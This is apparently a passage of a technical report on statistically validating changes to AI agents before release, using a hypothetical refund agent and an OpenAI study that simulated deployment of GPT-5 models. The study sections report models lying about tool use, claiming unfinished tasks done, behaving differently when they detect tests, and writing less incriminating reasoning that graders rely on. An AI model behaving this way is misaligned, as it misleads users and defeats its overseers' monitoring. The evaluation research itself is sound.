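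Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, concludes that validation against a "Vision Zero" fatal-crash criterion typically takes only millions of miles, though it takes 1.9 billion in Sweden because fatal crashes there are already so rare. The figure of 275 million follows from the American death rate by simple arithmetic, so a requirement in the low millions must rest on a different criterion or benchmark. The spread between countries shows how much the required mileage depends on that choice.

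Another reply is to count a more common event. In the mailing-list discussion *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal. By his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied in the same thread that this holds only if the autonomous cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

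The refund company could likewise count every breach of policy, including trivial ones, and infer the rate of large wrongful payments from the usual ratio of such payments to breaches. This would give an answer sooner, but it assumes that the new agent has the same ratio as the old one. If the new agent made fewer small errors but more large ones, the company could mistake it for an improvement.

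None of this sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that readers had credited them with setting such a limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, when they had only shown how much testing each claim would need. Whether that much testing is practical depends on the system. Authorities have drawn different practical conclusions. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 to be assumed for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate protection. An avionics document quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability, on the grounds that their results did not deserve confidence.

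### Adding evidence from before the test

The analysis so far has treated the agent as a black box, but its developers usually know more, such as how they built it and how earlier versions turned out. With Bayesian statistics, an assessor can use this knowledge to choose a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update it with the test results.

Choosing a full distribution is difficult, and a careless choice can produce almost any answer. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review, the assessor names the failure rate *b* that the system must not exceed, a stricter target ε that the developers aimed for, and a confidence θ that they achieved it. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that leads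 to the least confidence in the system. This worst prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above *b*, because a system that only just misses the requirement is the hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

#### A worked case

The refund company wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000. On testing alone, it would need 300,000 clean cases for 95% confidence, and it has 100,000. Suppose the developers aimed for 1 in a million, and an assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. An agent at 1 in a million would pass the replay with probability 0.905, and an agent just above 1 in 100,000 with probability 0.368. The result is

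(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.957

The company can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 with 95.7% confidence, using a third of the cases it would otherwise need. But the assessor was already 90% confident before the replay that the rate was at most 1 in a million. If that starting confidence had been 50%, the same clean replay would support the company's claim with only 71% confidence.

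The next table shows how confident the assessor must be beforehand to reach 95% confidence after 100,000 clean cases. In each row, the developers' target is ten times stricter than the claim.

| Claim | Developers' target | Confidence in the target before the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 88.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 94.6% |

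For the weakest claim, almost all the confidence comes from the replay, and even a very sceptical assessor ends up convinced. For a claim of 1 in a million, the replay adds less than half a percentage point, and the rest has to come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found the same pattern in an example measured in hours of operation. After 1,000 hours without failure, an observer could believe that a system had an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had believed at the start that the chance was close to even.

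The 88.5% in the middle row could come from the record of earlier products from the same team. If an assessor starts with no view, and *k* out of *k* earlier products met their target, the probability that the next one will is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Seven successes give 8/9, or 88.9%, which is just enough. But showing that one earlier agent met a target of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean requests, so the company would need roughly 21 months of live traffic for all seven. The seven agents would also have to be similar to the new one in whatever ways affect reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

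#### The possibility that there are no faults

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use a prior of this kind to explain how aircraft certification can work when nobody can test for a billion hours. They suggest that careful development gives assessors grounds to believe that the software may have no serious faults at all. Let *f* be the probability that it has none, and *q* the failure rate if it has some. The probability of surviving *n* flights is then

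*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink with *n*. If *f* is 99%, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however many flights it makes. The second term covers the case where the software has faults. Test flights need only support confidence in the first few months with a small fleet, and those months then support confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet.

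Rushby and colleagues present this as a theory still to be tested, partly by asking what values of *f* certifiers would accept. The theory suits a small, simple program, such as the refund company's cap on payments, much better than it suits the agent. A high *f* for the agent would mean a high probability that no wording from any customer could ever lead to a wrongful payment, and it is hard to see what evidence about a language model would support that.

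#### When more clean cases lower confidence

The worked case assumed that requests are independent. Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor has some doubt about this assumption, a longer record without failures can eventually make them less confident in the system, and seeing a few failures can sometimes leave them more confident than seeing none.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor gives 80% probability to a good agent with a failure rate of 1 in a million, 10% to a poor agent with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 10% to a poor agent with a rate of 1 in 100. The cases are independent for the first two agents, but for the third they are so alike that they all pass or all fail. The probability of the good agent rises to 88% after 100,000 cases without a failure, then falls to 29% after 3 million. Even a good agent would probably have failed by then, so the unbroken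 record has become evidence that the cases are copies of each other, which a single isolated failure would have ruled out.

The refund company should check how varied its log is before spending money on a longer one, because extra cases from the same few situations would not settle whether the log is varied enough.

### "Proven in use" and the effect of a change

The old refund agent may have a much longer record than any replay. If it has handled 12 million requests in a year without a wrongful payment, the 95% bound on its failure rate is 1 in 4 million. Engineers call an argument from such a record "proven in use", and use it to justify putting an existing component into a new product. The company would like to apply the old agent's record to its replacement, particularly if the two differ by only a few lines of instructions.

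*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) requires a service record to be a good statistical sample before it can support a claim. The component must have operated in an environment representative of the intended one, and its operators must have recorded every failure and all the time in use. The refund agent's failures would be hard to record, since a customer who receives money by mistake has little reason to report it. A year without complaints may mean only that nobody looked for wrongful payments.

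Schäbe and Braband illustrate the problems with two well-known accidents. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. By their rough estimate, the machines had accumulated about 50,000 hours of use before the first incident. The lowest safety level in IEC 61508, the standard they cite, requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the record was too short to justify even that level. One of the faults appeared only when an operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the early record came partly from people too slow to trigger the fault.

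The other accident involved a component that its engineers had left unchanged. The Ariane 5 rocket reused a guidance subsystem from Ariane 4, and the engineers reduced testing because of its good record. Ariane 5 accelerated sideways faster than Ariane 4, so a number in the reused software went out of range. The guidance computers crashed, and the first flight failed in 1996. Schäbe and Braband assume that the subsystem worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 39 missions, and it would apply only to missions like those of Ariane 4.

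A change to the software itself breaks the link more directly. Schäbe and Braband conclude that engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after a bug fix. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that even a small fix is risky because it can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much that fault can reduce reliability. The old record contains no information about a fault that did not exist at the time. A reworded instruction to a language model is at least as worrying as a bug fix, because it can alter the agent's response to any request.

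#### When some of the old record still counts

The company can bound the new agent's failure rate by comparing its actions with the old agent's. Let *q* be the old agent's failure rate and *d* the probability that the two agents act differently on a request. The new agent can make a wrongful payment only where the old one would have made the same payment or where the two differ, so its failure rate is at most *q* + *d*. If the agents act identically on all 100,000 logged requests, *d* is at most 3 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Using the old record saves reviewers a great deal of work because nobody has to judge the outputs, but the bound is no better than a fully reviewed clean replay would give. If the agents differ on 4% of requests, as in the earlier table of their decisions, the bound is too loose to be useful.

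The company can get more from the old record by leaving part of the system unchanged. For example, the record of the program that issues the money still applies if nobody changes that program and the new agent sends it the same kinds of instructions as before. Ariane 5 shows that both conditions matter.

Another option is to keep the old agent as a veto, so that the new agent's payment goes out only if the old agent would have paid at least as much on the same request. Every wrongful payment is then one that the old agent would also have got wrong, provided that overpaying and paying the wrong customer are the only ways a payment can be wrongful. The old agent's bound therefore still holds as long as customers send the same kinds of request. But the company still refuses every valid claim that the old agent refused.

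Without a veto, the company needs a reason to believe that the new agent is no worse than the old one. Salako and Zhao cite work by Littlewood and colleagues that adapts conservative Bayesian inference to such evidence. In a simple version for the worked case, if an assessor is 95% sure that the old agent's failure rate is at most 1 in a million, and 95% sure that the new agent is no worse, then the assessor can be at least 90% sure that the new agent meets the same target. After a clean replay of 100,000 independent requests, the assessor can be 95.7% sure of a looser bound, a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000.

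The argument now depends mostly on being 95% sure that the new agent is no worse. Littlewood and Strigini accept arguments of this kind only if each change is small, the parts interact in simple and well-understood ways, and every version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record of its own. A tighter cap on refunds could meet those conditions, but replacing the language model behind the agent would not, because that affects every decision the agent makes.

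## Estimating what the changed system would have done

Suppose the old refund agent refused a request that the new agent would pay. The log contains the customer's message, the order record and the refusal, but not what would have happened after a payment, because the old agent didn't pay. Replaying the log gives the company the new agent's decision on every request, but the consequence of that decision only where the old agent decided the same way.

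The gap matters most when customers may be lying and the order record doesn't show whether they are. Suppose the company asks the courier to investigate a claim about a broken parcel only after it has paid. It then knows how many of the paid claims were false, but not how many of the refused ones were. If the old agent had any skill at spotting liars, a larger share of the refused claims were false, so a new agent that pays more readily will do worse than the company would predict from past payments.

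The company can reweight the outcomes it recorded so that they represent the new agent's decisions. Or it can have the new agent write a reply to each recorded situation and grade that reply.

### Reweighting the logged outcomes

A policy is any rule for choosing actions. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform, using data gathered under another. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) describes this ability as important wherever deploying a bad policy can be dangerous or costly.

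The standard method works if the old agent made its decisions partly at random and the company knows the probabilities. Let O(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the old agent takes action *a* on request *x*, and N(*a* | *x*) the same probability for the new agent. Let *h*ᵢ be 1 if logged case *i* ended in a wrongful payment and 0 otherwise. With *n* logged cases, the estimated rate of wrongful payments under the new agent is

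Ĥ = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ × N(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / O(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses this formula, with rewards in place of harms, for systems that choose one action per case. The fraction corrects for how often each action appears in the log. If the old agent took an action with probability 0.1 and the new one would take it with probability 0.3, the log contains a third as many examples of it as the new agent would produce, so each example counts three times. The company can estimate N by running the new agent several times on each logged request, without paying anyone.

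#### A worked case with 100 approvals

Suppose a log contains 10,000 requests of one kind, such as claims for lost parcels worth less than $50. The old agent approved 1% of them at random and refused the rest, while the new agent would approve 50%. Each of the roughly 100 logged approvals is weighted by the new approval rate divided by the old, which is 0.50/0.01, or 50. If 4 of the 100 turned out to be wrongful, the estimate for the new agent is 4 × 50, or 200 wrongful payments per 10,000 requests.

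The 9,900 refusals add nothing to this figure, since a refusal can't be a wrongful payment. The estimate of harm from 5,000 future approvals is therefore based on 100 past ones, and one more wrongful payment in the log would have raised it from 200 to 250. A standard 95% confidence interval for 4 cases out of 100 runs from about 1% to 10%, or between 55 and 500 wrongful payments.

If the old agent had approved none of these requests, O would be zero for approvals and the fraction would be undefined, so there would be no estimate. A computer program might still report zero wrongful payments, because it adds up only the logged cases and, with no approvals in the log, never reaches the division by zero. The company has to check separately that the log contains enough examples of every action the new agent would take.

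A better estimator can't make up for the missing approvals. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) proves a lower limit on any estimator's error, which depends on the probability that the log contains none of the actions in question. For a rarer kind of request with only 100 logged cases and the same 1% approval rate, the probability that the log contains no approvals is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

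#### When the old decisions were not random

The estimate in the worked case depends on staff having picked the 1% at random. Suppose they had instead phoned the customers and paid the 1% who sounded honest. Perhaps 1% of those claims were false, compared with 10% of the others. The formula would then predict 50 wrongful payments per 10,000 requests, but the new agent, which doesn't phone customers, would make nearly 500. No one could detect the error from the log unless someone had recorded the calls.

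Many deployed systems make decisions without any randomness. If a rule always refuses claims from new accounts, the log will never show what happens when such claims are paid. A language model's output is partly random, but companies rarely record the probability that it would approve each request. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) computes confidence intervals without those probabilities, but the log must still contain some approvals.

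The weights also grow with the length of an interaction. If an agent takes ten actions in a conversation, such as looking up the order, asking for a photograph and offering a voucher, the weight of the conversation is the product of ten fractions. If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each recorded action, that weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A handful of such conversations can determine the estimate.

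### From an estimate to a release gate

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) warns that a single estimate can be far off when the log contains little relevant information, so it recommends confidence bounds for high-stakes decisions such as medical treatment. But Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) note in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that most off-policy evaluation methods do not guarantee accuracy.

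High-confidence off-policy evaluation supplies one. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines the task as finding a lower bound on a policy's value that is correct with a confidence chosen in advance. For harm, the company wants an upper bound instead. One common choice is an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* also uses. With confidence 1 − δ, the true rate of wrongful payments is at most

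Ĥ + √(2*V* ln(2/δ)/*n*) + 7*b* ln(2/δ)/(3(*n* − 1))

Here *V* is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the log, and *b* is the largest value a weighted outcome can take. In the worked case, *b* is 50 and *V* is about 1. At 95% confidence, the two added terms are 0.027 and 0.043, so the bound is 0.09, or 900 wrongful payments per 10,000 requests, compared with an estimate of 200.

The inequality is loose because it has to hold for any mixture of weights. If none of the 100 approvals had been wrongful, it would still give a bound of 430. The simpler zero-failure bound from the previous section, applied to the same 100 approvals, would give 3% of 5,000, or 150. It applies here only because every approval has the same weight.

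The bound depends heavily on how often the old agent approved requests. If it had approved 10% of the same 10,000 requests instead of 1%, with the same share of false claims, each approval would have a weight of 5 and the bound would fall from 900 to about 330.

#### The Seldonian safety test

Philip Thomas and colleagues later built such bounds into a general design for learning algorithms, which they called Seldonian. The user defines the harm, sets a limit on it, and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a system that exceeds the limit. The algorithm divides the data in two, using one part to choose a candidate and the other to compute an upper bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old system stays in place.

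This requires evidence that the change is safe before it is released, as a release gate should. If there is too little data, the change is blocked, whereas a gate based only on the estimate could approve it because of a few lucky cases. The guarantee depends on the same assumptions about the log and the oracle as the zero-failure bound.

The drawback is that good candidates may fail the test for a long time. Suppose the refund company accepts at most 300 wrongful payments per 10,000 requests and the new agent's true rate is 200. With the inequality above and the old 1% approval rate, the part of the log set aside for the test would need roughly 150,000 requests of this one kind, but the entire log contains only 100,000 requests of all kinds.

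Methods that need less data make stronger assumptions. *Bootstrapping with Models* combines repeated resampling of the data with a learned model of the environment, and describes the resulting bounds as approximate. Thomas and Brunskill's estimator, MAGIC, also uses a learned model, and they report that its mean squared error is often orders of magnitude smaller than that of earlier methods. For the refund company, such a model might use past payments for broken parcels to predict the losses from fraud if it also paid for lost ones. If customers lie more often about lost parcels, the prediction will be too low, and a log with too few payments for lost parcels can't correct it.

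### Regenerating the response

Reweighting suits an agent that chooses among a few actions. It does not work for free text, because two versions of a language model will almost never write the same long reply, so the log contains almost no examples of the new version's replies to reweight. Running the new model on the recorded conversation avoids this problem and does not require the old model's probabilities. But the developers then have to judge the new reply themselves, because no customer received it.

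Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and compared their forecasts with what happened after release. Few companies publish that comparison. Their method has five steps.

1. They draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the deployed model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
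2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Grading models with fixed instructions count the replies that show each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

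The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026, including roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The researchers left out business customers, outside developers and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine concern conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have completed an unfinished task. In calculator hacking, one of these nine, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

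#### When the researchers made the forecasts

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. After release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team inspected the production measurements used to test them. Nobody could therefore have adjusted the new forecasts to match the results, but OpenAI did not have these forecasts when it decided to release the model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning the update.

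The researchers also changed the comparison after seeing the results. They corrected a programming error that had weakened one rival method and a copying error that had made another look worse. All the figures below for GPT-5.4 include these corrections.

#### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's existing tests, whose difficult prompts come from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. These tests cover only nine of the content categories. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor.

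The simulation predicted the direction of large changes well. Across three releases, the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases that the difficult prompts also covered. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

Only four of those 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The simulation gave correct predictions for all four, and the difficult prompts for two. In three of the difficult prompts' six misses across the 13 cases, a test on extremism found no failures in either version and so gave no prediction. For the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts gave 9 correct predictions and the simulation gave 8.

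Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test for improvement gave p = 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first forecasts, the only ones made before release, did no better (p = 0.64). The next table shows some of the successes and failures, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

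| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Mentioning in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools would have given anyone deciding on the release a very useful warning, which they could not have got by assuming that rates would stay the same. But the forecast for calculator hacking would have misled them, because it predicted a large decrease and the behaviour became three times as common.

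Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation was closer than the unchanged-rate assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favors the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change must be wrong by at least that factor. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

OpenAI's announcement reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the published rates show that assuming no change from the previous model gives about the same median error. The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs. Much of this correlation arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Across the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation with actual rates is about 0.88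 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

For a release gate, the direction of the errors is more worrying than their typical size. Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. If the refund company's simulation erred the same way, the company would need to set its limit well below the rate of wrongful payments it could afford.

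The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a simulation run afterwards on that release would have revealed it. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it involves a single, fairly common behaviour. Together with the failed forecast for GPT-5.4, this result suggests that a simulation can reveal a behaviour but still poorly estimate how often it will occur.

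#### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the test set-up differs from the live system, or because users send the new model different messages. To measure these two errors separately, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, using its own conversations from after release. The environment error is the difference between the rates in that run and the rates in production. The prompt-distribution error is the difference between the rates in that run and those in the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2.

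Suppose the refund company forecasts 2 wrongful payments per 10,000 requests and finds 12 after release. It then runs the requests that the new agent received after release through the same test set-up and gets 3. The change in requests accounts for a factor of 1.5, from 2 to 3. The remaining factor of 4, from 3 to 12, comes from differences between the test set-up and the live system. Perhaps the live order database sometimes fails to answer, and the agent pays when it can't find the order, while the test database always answers. Here the two factors multiply to 6, but in other cases one could raise the rate while the other lowers it, so the forecast could look accurate despite both errors.

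At OpenAI, most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without those errors, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated replies in the simulation and the software that served real users, and they report that they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can copy their own production software more easily than they can predict their users. The researchers would have to test the fix on a later release to confirm that it works.

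A company can partly check its test environment before release by simulating the old system on its past conversations and comparing the results with the known rates. If the refund company's test environment can't reproduce the old agent's error rate, there is little reason to trust its forecast for the new one. A match is weaker evidence, because the new agent may use a tool that the old one rarely used.

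The prompt-distribution error was small here, but it may be larger for other changes. The models were successive members of one family, and people used them in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about models that offer new uses or tools. They also found that rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was changing the model's instructions at the same time. They now suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have been better.

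#### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Regenerating replies in real conversations removes many of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 99% of conventional evaluations. For ordinary chat, this is probably the method's clearest advantage over hand-written test cases.

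### Simulating the tools

An agent that acts is harder to simulate than one that only replies. If the new refund agent looks up an order that the old one never looked up, the test set-up has to return a result. Running the agent on the live systems would give realistic answers, but the test could then cause the payments it was supposed to prevent.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.5 continue about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4, while another language model simulated the tools. This simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands that needed no outside resources on the copy and return the real result.

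To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That is an impressive improvement, but a judge that can't tell simulated sessions from real ones may still miss differences that matter for rare failures. Suppose the simulated order database gives an unrealistic answer once in 5,000 sessions, and the agent makes a wrongful payment every time. The judge would still score close to 50%, but the simulation would add 2 wrongful payments per 10,000 sessions. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own sessions gives more direct evidence. OpenAI describes the resulting rates of misbehaviour as just about within the error bars of the real ones.

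OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which graders in the earlier study relied on to detect misconduct. If the graders for Astra relied on it too, part of the drop could come from misbehaviour they could no longer detect, which would be another case of a grader's errors changing with the version.

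Simulations may also become less convincing as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can show a model that it is being tested and influence its behaviour, even when the task comes from real use. It therefore calls for repeated checks that the results still predict what happens in live deployment.

### Using public conversations instead of private logs

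An outside auditor usually has no access to a company's logs, and a company with a new product has none yet. OpenAI's researchers tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the resulting rates with those in production.

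Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, and it gives auditors a rough way to check a company's own figures.

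Some forecasts were much worse than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested five models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual value. In the six categories most closely related to work with tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Public chats would be a poor substitute for the refund company's own log, because its agent's most expensive mistakes involve looking up orders and sending money.

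### What happens after the next reply

OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply from the new model. The user never reads that reply, so the simulation doesn't include the user's reaction or anything that happens later.

In the refund example, suppose the new agent politely refuses false claims and invites the customer to add details. Each time it receives such a claim, it has a 2% chance of paying. Simulating only the next reply measures this rate correctly. But if dishonest customers try up to five times, each has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, chance of getting the money. A blunter agent with the same error rate per reply might discourage them after the first attempt and lose much less.

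The old agent also shaped the recorded conversations. Suppose it always asked for a photograph first, and many dishonest customers gave up at that point. Every longer conversation in the log then contains a photograph and comes from a customer who was willing to send one. If the new agent tends to skip the request, most of its real conversations will differ from the later stages of the recorded ones. When tested on the log, the new agent may perform very well on situations that the old agent had already made safe.

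Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, which favours the simpler method for the behaviours they measured. However, their graders looked for misbehaviour in a single reply, and a reply containing hate or an invented fact is a failure whatever the user does next. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about losses that build up through repeated attempts.

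Simulating more turns would require a model of the customers. The company could have a language model play them, but this would show how the language model reacts to a refusal, and real customers may react differently because they have money at stake. Effects that spread between customers are even harder to simulate. If a customer discovers that the new agent pays whenever someone mentions a lawyer and posts this on a forum, the mix of requests will change within days. Only a live trial can record how people respond to the new agent.

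Reweighting is better in this one respect because it uses outcomes from customers who actually received a payment or a refusal. The refund company can combine the methods by regenerating the new agent's decisions, then weighting the recorded outcomes of cases where the old agent made the same decisions. It still can't learn about customer reactions that the old agent never provoked.

### Failures too rare for a simulation

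Even a perfect simulation misses failures that don't occur in the conversations it samples. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of 1 million independent conversations contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So about nine times out of ten, the simulation would not include the failure. After release, the failure would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million conversations a day. By the rule of three, the simulation would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including the failure at least once. In its announcement, OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for anything rarer.

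Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could deliberately sample more of the risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling. The correction is again a weight, this time on the requests instead of the actions. Suppose the failure occurs only in disputes about large payments, which make up 1% of conversations, and in only one of every 100,000 such disputes. If disputes make up half of 1 million simulated conversations instead of 1%, the chance of seeing the failure at least once rises from under 10% to over 99%. Each dispute then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, in the estimate of the overall failure rate.

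This works only if someone knows in advance where the danger is. It also requires 500,000 different disputes, and a company would need a log of about 50 million conversations to find that many. The refund company's log of 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 disputes.

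## Testing many candidate changes on the same history

The bounds in the last two sections assume the company tests one finished candidate. In practice, developers reword an instruction, replay the log, look at the result and try again, and an automated system can repeat this hundreds of times. Each attempt is another chance for a change with no real benefit to pass by luck.

Suppose the refund company's gate approves a change if it beats the current agent on the log at the 5% significance level. A change with no effect then passes 5% of the time. If developers submit 200 such changes, about 10 will pass. If the results are independent, the chance that the gate stops all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500. If developers also submit 10 real improvements and 8 of them pass, more than half of the roughly 18 approved changes have no effect, even though each ineffective change had only a 5%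 chance of passing. Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) tested ten mechanisms for improving a coding agent, one at a time, on the same 52 tasks. The highest score, 36 tasks solved, came from a mechanism that had made no changes, so the agent had run in the same configuration as the control, which solved 29. Sengupta discovered this in the event logs, but a gate based only on scores would have attributed the seven extra tasks to the mechanism.

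### Correcting the zero-failure bound

If one candidate agent replays the log without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3.0 per 100,000 requests. If the company tests 200 agents that all fail at exactly that rate, each has a 5% chance of a clean replay, so the company should expect about 10 clean replays.

The standard correction uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at 5%, the company allows each of the 200 candidates a probability of 0.05/200. The bound becomes

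*p* ≈ ln(200/0.05) / 100,000 ≈ 8.3 / 100,000

The company can now release any candidate that replayed cleanly and claim, with 95% confidence, that it makes at most 83 wrongful payments a month, up from the limit of 30 for a single candidate. The increase is modest because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

This correction requires the company to choose all 200 candidates before seeing any results. But developers usually choose the next change by looking at how the last one did. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this adaptive analysis in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The later candidates then depend on the log, so the log is no longer an independent test of them.

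The union bound still works if the company counts every candidate that its developers might have built. Suppose the gate answers only "pass" or "fail". The first candidate is fixed. The second can depend on one answer, so there are two possibilities for it, and there are four for the third. The total for 200 rounds is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹⁹, or just under 2²⁰⁰, although the developers build only 200 of them. The bound becomes

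*p* ≈ (200 × ln 2 + ln(1/0.05)) / 100,000 ≈ 142 / 100,000

This is a worst case, and the company can avoid most of it by limiting what the answers reveal. If the search stops at the first candidate that passes, every earlier answer was "fail", so only one sequence of candidates is possible and the bound returns to 8.3. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in a method called SparseValidate. Answers reveal little about the data when nearly all of them are the same.

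| How developers choose candidates | Possible candidates | 95% bound per 100,000 | Wrongful payments a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 200 fixed in advance | 200 | 8.3 | 83 |
| Up to 200, stopping at the first pass | 200 | 8.3 | 83 |
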